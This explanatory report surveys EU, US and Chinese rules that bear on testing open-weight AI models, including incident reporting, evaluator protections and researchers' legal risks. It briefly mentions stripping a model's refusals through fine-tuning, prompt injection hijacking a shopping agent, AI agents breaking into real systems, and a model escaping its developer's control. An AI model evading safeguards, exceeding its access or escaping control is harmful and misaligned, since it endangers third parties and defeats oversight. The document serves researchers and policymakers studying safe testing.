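DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, uses 37 billion parameters at once and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek's model was at least as capable on many tests, so the threshold can miss efficient models unless the Commission designates them.

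Both models came out before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Newer models get no such delay.

### Serious incidents and outside evaluators

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the provider must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has published a standard form for reporting incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

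A serious incident involves real harm, such as a death or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure. A model that writes weapon instructions in a laboratory hasn't caused such harm, so even a large catalogue of harmful outputs doesn't necessarily require a report. The provider should still use the catalogue when it assesses the model's risks.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, sets deadlines for a provider's first report of a serious incident. The provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the provider learns that its model was involved, which it may never learn if somebody ran a private copy.

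The public sees little of this information. Confidentiality rules cover what authorities receive, and the Code asks developers to publish summaries of their safety reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code is more helpful to outside evaluators. Developers that sign its safety chapter must have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators. After release, they must also give some independent evaluators free access. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as leaving users' data alone and following the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

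At the start of 2026, Meta and the major Chinese developers had not signed. An evaluator of a Chinese open-weight model therefore probably can't rely on the promise against retaliation, but doesn't need the promise of access because the weights are public.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the company needs to document only its own changes, according to the FAQ. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that when the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

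Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals. Suppose that a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The money would then buy 2,200 hours, or

2,200 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹ operations

If GLM-5.3 counts as having systemic risk, this is about a thousandth of the amount that would make Anthropic its provider. A hobbyist who modifies a model outside any commercial activity may not be placing it on the market.

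The rule spares thousands of small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also means that someone who uploads a model with its safeguards removed will rarely have a provider's duties. A separate rule bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content in the EU, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

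### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing Heise, adds that it can have a model withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases. For an open-weight model, such an order would cover the developer's own files but not private copies.

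The AI Office sent its first formal questions in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so he may have seen the letters.

Mondaq describes one set of requests to developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training content or taken part in informal talks. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies received requests too, but it describes replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. The two accounts may have combined the requests differently. The Commission hasn't named the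 companies, and a request doesn't mean a company broke the law.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. In an open letter, three civil society groups and their supporters urged EU leaders to go further where necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to develop ways to verify what developers declare about their models. Open weights make some of this checking easier, since the AI Office can rerun a developer's safety tests without the developer's help.

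An outside researcher who finds a flaw has no obvious official channel for a complaint. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels. The general complaints tool excludes model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. The anonymous whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider. The third channel accepts complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55, but the European Commission offers it to companies that have built an AI system on the provider's model. The recipe site could use it to complain about Larch 2's developer, but a university that had only tested the model probably couldn't. The university could still write to the AI Office or the scientific panel, though neither would have to treat the letter as a formal complaint.

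### Voluntary testing and state laws in America

The US federal approach relies on cooperation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified through classified testing.

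The order doesn't distinguish between open-weight and closed models, and it prohibits using this arrangement to require a licence to release either. It doesn't require anyone to publish the test results.

CAISI's work with developers is voluntary too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that major developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. CAISI can test published weights without an agreement, as it did in its studies of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2.

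States have created firmer duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

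SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but its training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's. By the estimates above, the largest Llama 3.1 model is below that threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing needed to reach it. California might also struggle to collect a penalty from a company that does no business in the United States.

The incidents California's law covers are severe, such as a death after a model escapes its developer's control. A harmful transcript from an ordinary test wouldn't count. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This resembles the marginal-risk argument, because both depend on what the model adds.

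Individual reports stay out of the state's public records. From 2027 the emergency services office will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers, including those that publish their models' weights, to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive these reports and publish its own each year, so outsiders may again see a summary rather than the original evidence. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Federal legislation could also affect both state laws. Pillsbury, another law firm, described a bipartisan draft in June that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

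| Rule | When it applies | Does it reach open weights? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary general-purpose models | Roughly above 10²³ operations | Yes, with fewer duties for open-source models | Summary of training content |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵, or by designation | Yes, in full | The same, and sometimes a safety summary |
| US executive order | Advanced cyber abilities | Yes, if the developer volunteers | Nothing guaranteed |
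| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Yes | Developers' safety documents and an annual summary of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Yes | Developers' safety documents and the office's annual report |

### China's rules on services and vulnerabilities

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Z.ai therefore has these duties when its own chatbot produces illegal content in China, but the measures don't cover someone in Belgium who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server.

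Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* finds that most of China's AI rules apply only to companies that provide services. One exception is a labelling rule from September 2025, which requires people who publish AI-generated content online to declare it.

Researchers in China may face greater legal risk from the country's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities. A maker of networked products must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days. Other people generally can't publish one before the maker has a fix, or share an undisclosed one with foreign organisations other than the maker. It isn't clear whether a model's tendency to give dangerous advice counts as a vulnerability, but a prompt injection that takes over a shopping agent might. A Chinese co-author should therefore get legal advice before sending unpublished attack texts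 to colleagues in Europe.

China may also restrict future releases. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the country's standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*, citing Reuters, reports that officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. An expert panel suggested requiring registration for basic open-source tools and a security review for advanced ones, and either barring public release of the most sensitive or limiting it to China. Such limits would leave foreign testers with older models to examine.

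### What researchers risk when they test a model

Someone who tests a closed model through an account agrees to its terms of service, which often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. The developer can close the account and might sue for breach of contract. For downloaded weights, a licence replaces those terms. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping a copyright notice. Others are stricter, such as Llama's, which includes a use policy that forbids generating certain harmful content and has no general exception for testing.

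Computer-misuse laws punish people who enter a system without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that people don't violate the main federal computer-misuse law merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But this policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and testing whether a model gives racist replies may not count as security research. European laws vary by country, and Belgium and Portugal are among those that have created protections for researchers who report security flaws.

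A researcher who runs a model on their own computer isn't accessing anyone else's system. Running an agent with internet access is legally riskier because it may break into a real system, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The White House's order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to access computers illegally. A researcher who never meant the agent to attack anyone would have a defence, but disconnecting the machine from the internet is safer.

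American copyright law forbids people to bypass the technical locks that control access to protected works. In 2024 researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI. The office refused, largely because the obstacles the researchers described, such as account closures, came from the companies' terms of service rather than this law. People don't have to bypass any such lock to download openly published weights.

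| Legal risk | Through the developer's service | On the researcher's own offline machine |
|---|---|---|
| Closed account or breach of terms | Substantial if the terms forbid attacks | Small, though the licence still applies |
| Unauthorised access to a computer | Possible | Almost none |
| Bypassing a technical lock | Possible | Small |
| Publishing copied text or false claims | The same | The same |
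| Holding illegal outputs | Present, though the service may block them | Often greater, because the files stay on the machine |

### The safe-harbour proposal and its adoption

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, who later led the FLARE-AI project, and his co-authors proposed that developers offer two kinds of safe harbour. Under the legal one, developers would promise not to sue researchers who tested in good faith and followed reasonable disclosure rules. The technical one would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or they could hear appeals from people whose accounts they had closed.

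The technical promise matters because lawsuits are much rarer than account closures. But a broad promise would be easy to abuse, since attackers can also claim to be doing research. Vetting would screen out some impostors, though it has the same drawbacks here as in gated access.

Several developers have adopted parts of the proposal and now promise legal protection for security research that follows their disclosure policies, but those policies may exclude reports of harmful content. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many companies, published a standard promise for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt. The EU's Code goes further by covering both legal and technical retaliation, but only for the evaluators and models within its scope. Longpre and colleagues still called such protections essential in 2026, and acknowledged that a better reporting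 system doesn't settle researchers' liability.

Researchers who test open-weight models mostly don't need a technical safe harbour, because nobody can close their accounts. A legal promise not to sue would still help where a licence restricts harmful uses or a developer threatens to sue over a publication. An open-weight developer could add a sentence to its licence allowing good-faith testing and publication of the results.

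No developer can give permission to break the criminal law, however, so a safe harbour wouldn't protect someone who held illegal images.

### Child sexual abuse material

If a model produces child sexual abuse material, the tester may commit a crime by saving the output, by showing it to the developer, or by keeping a copy in case somebody challenges the finding, all of which are normal steps with most other flaws. British law treats generating or downloading such an image as making it, and covers realistic synthetic images. American law covers computer-generated images that a viewer can't distinguish from real ones, and has separate rules for obscene drawings and other images. Some countries' laws also cover written material.

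A good reason for having the material may provide only a narrow defence, or none. For example, one American defence applies to a person who had fewer than three images, let nobody but the police see them, and promptly destroyed them or reported them. A tester who saved 50 images to calculate a failure rate couldn't use that defence. Emailing an image to the developer as proof could be a further offence.

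Running the model privately can increase the danger, because an image model on the tester's own computer may save the file automatically, while an online service may block the image before it reaches the tester. Testers therefore have a reason not to probe for such outputs without clear legal authority.

Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that only one, the AI Incident Database, included guidance on this material, though Google's security programme directed researchers to a separate process for illegal content. A reporter using any of the others could upload the evidence without learning that doing so might be illegal.

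Researchers can sometimes study the problem without viewing or collecting images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked a public collection of links to training images against digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and outside experts confirmed more than 1,000 matches. This method can show what a model may have learned, but not how often it produces new abuse images.

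In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected developers and child-protection organisations to test directly whether a model can create this material. The protection depends on detailed regulations and on the authorisation itself, so passing the bill isn't enough to cover an ordinary university laboratory. Researchers without an authorisation should assume the usual offences apply to them. The bill also included an offence of possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create such images, so the model file could be illegal as well as its outputs.

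### A European university with 500 transcripts

Suppose a university in an EU country downloads a Chinese open-weight text model under an MIT licence. It runs the model on an isolated server and wants to publish 500 harmful English transcripts with their prompts.

The AI Act does little to stop the university from publishing harmful outputs. The university hasn't developed the model or placed it on the market, so it isn't the provider and has no duty to report to the AI Office. It shouldn't rely on the Act's research exemption, which covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the wording reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. A commercial Chinese model doesn't fit that description, but a copy that the university adapted only for its own experiments could.

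The university doesn't need the developer's permission to test the model either. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the EU's Joint Research Centre similarly runs Chinese open-weight models on its own protected machines without having negotiated special access or licences with the developers.

What the university can publish depends mainly on what the transcripts contain. The counts below are invented, and national laws differ.

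| Transcripts | Legal concern | Sensible first step |
|---|---|---|
| 395 | No particular problem | Publish after an ordinary review |
| 40 | Long passages from books or songs | Cut them to short quotations |
| 25 | Praise of terrorism or Holocaust denial | Add research context and check national law |
| 20 | Detailed help with biological or chemical weapons | Withhold, and ask the export-control authority |
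| 18 | False accusations against real people | Remove names and identifying details |
| 2 | Sexual content involving a child | Stop copying or sharing, and get legal advice at once |

Some model outputs, such as the 40 transcripts with copied passages, may not be free to reuse. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models could reproduce. A researcher can usually quote enough to show that the model copied something, but printing a whole song is harder to justify.

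The 25 extremist transcripts are easier to defend as part of a study than on their own. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content can require a website to remove such material within an hour, but it excludes material published for genuine research or to counter terrorism. The university should explain the research purpose beside the transcripts, since a moderator who sees only an excerpt may not recognise it. Several countries' laws on Holocaust denial make similar allowances for research.

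Sending the 20 weapons transcripts outside the EU, even by email, may require an export licence. European export controls cover some technical information as well as equipment. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain a licence before sending an American journal his paper on how bird flu could spread between mammals. A court upheld the requirement the next year, but an appeal court later annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. Export law has exceptions for basic research and information already in the public domain, but a specialist should decide whether they apply to instructions written by a model. Sending the transcripts privately to the Chinese developer could also count as an export.

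The two transcripts involving a child need the quickest action. The university shouldn't attach them to a flaw report or send them to its ethics committee. Its lawyers should ask the police or the national hotline what to do with the files, because deleting evidence can also cause problems in some countries. The study can mention that the model produced such content, without describing it.

That leaves 395 transcripts that the university could publish quickly, and another 83 that it could publish after editing or a legal check.
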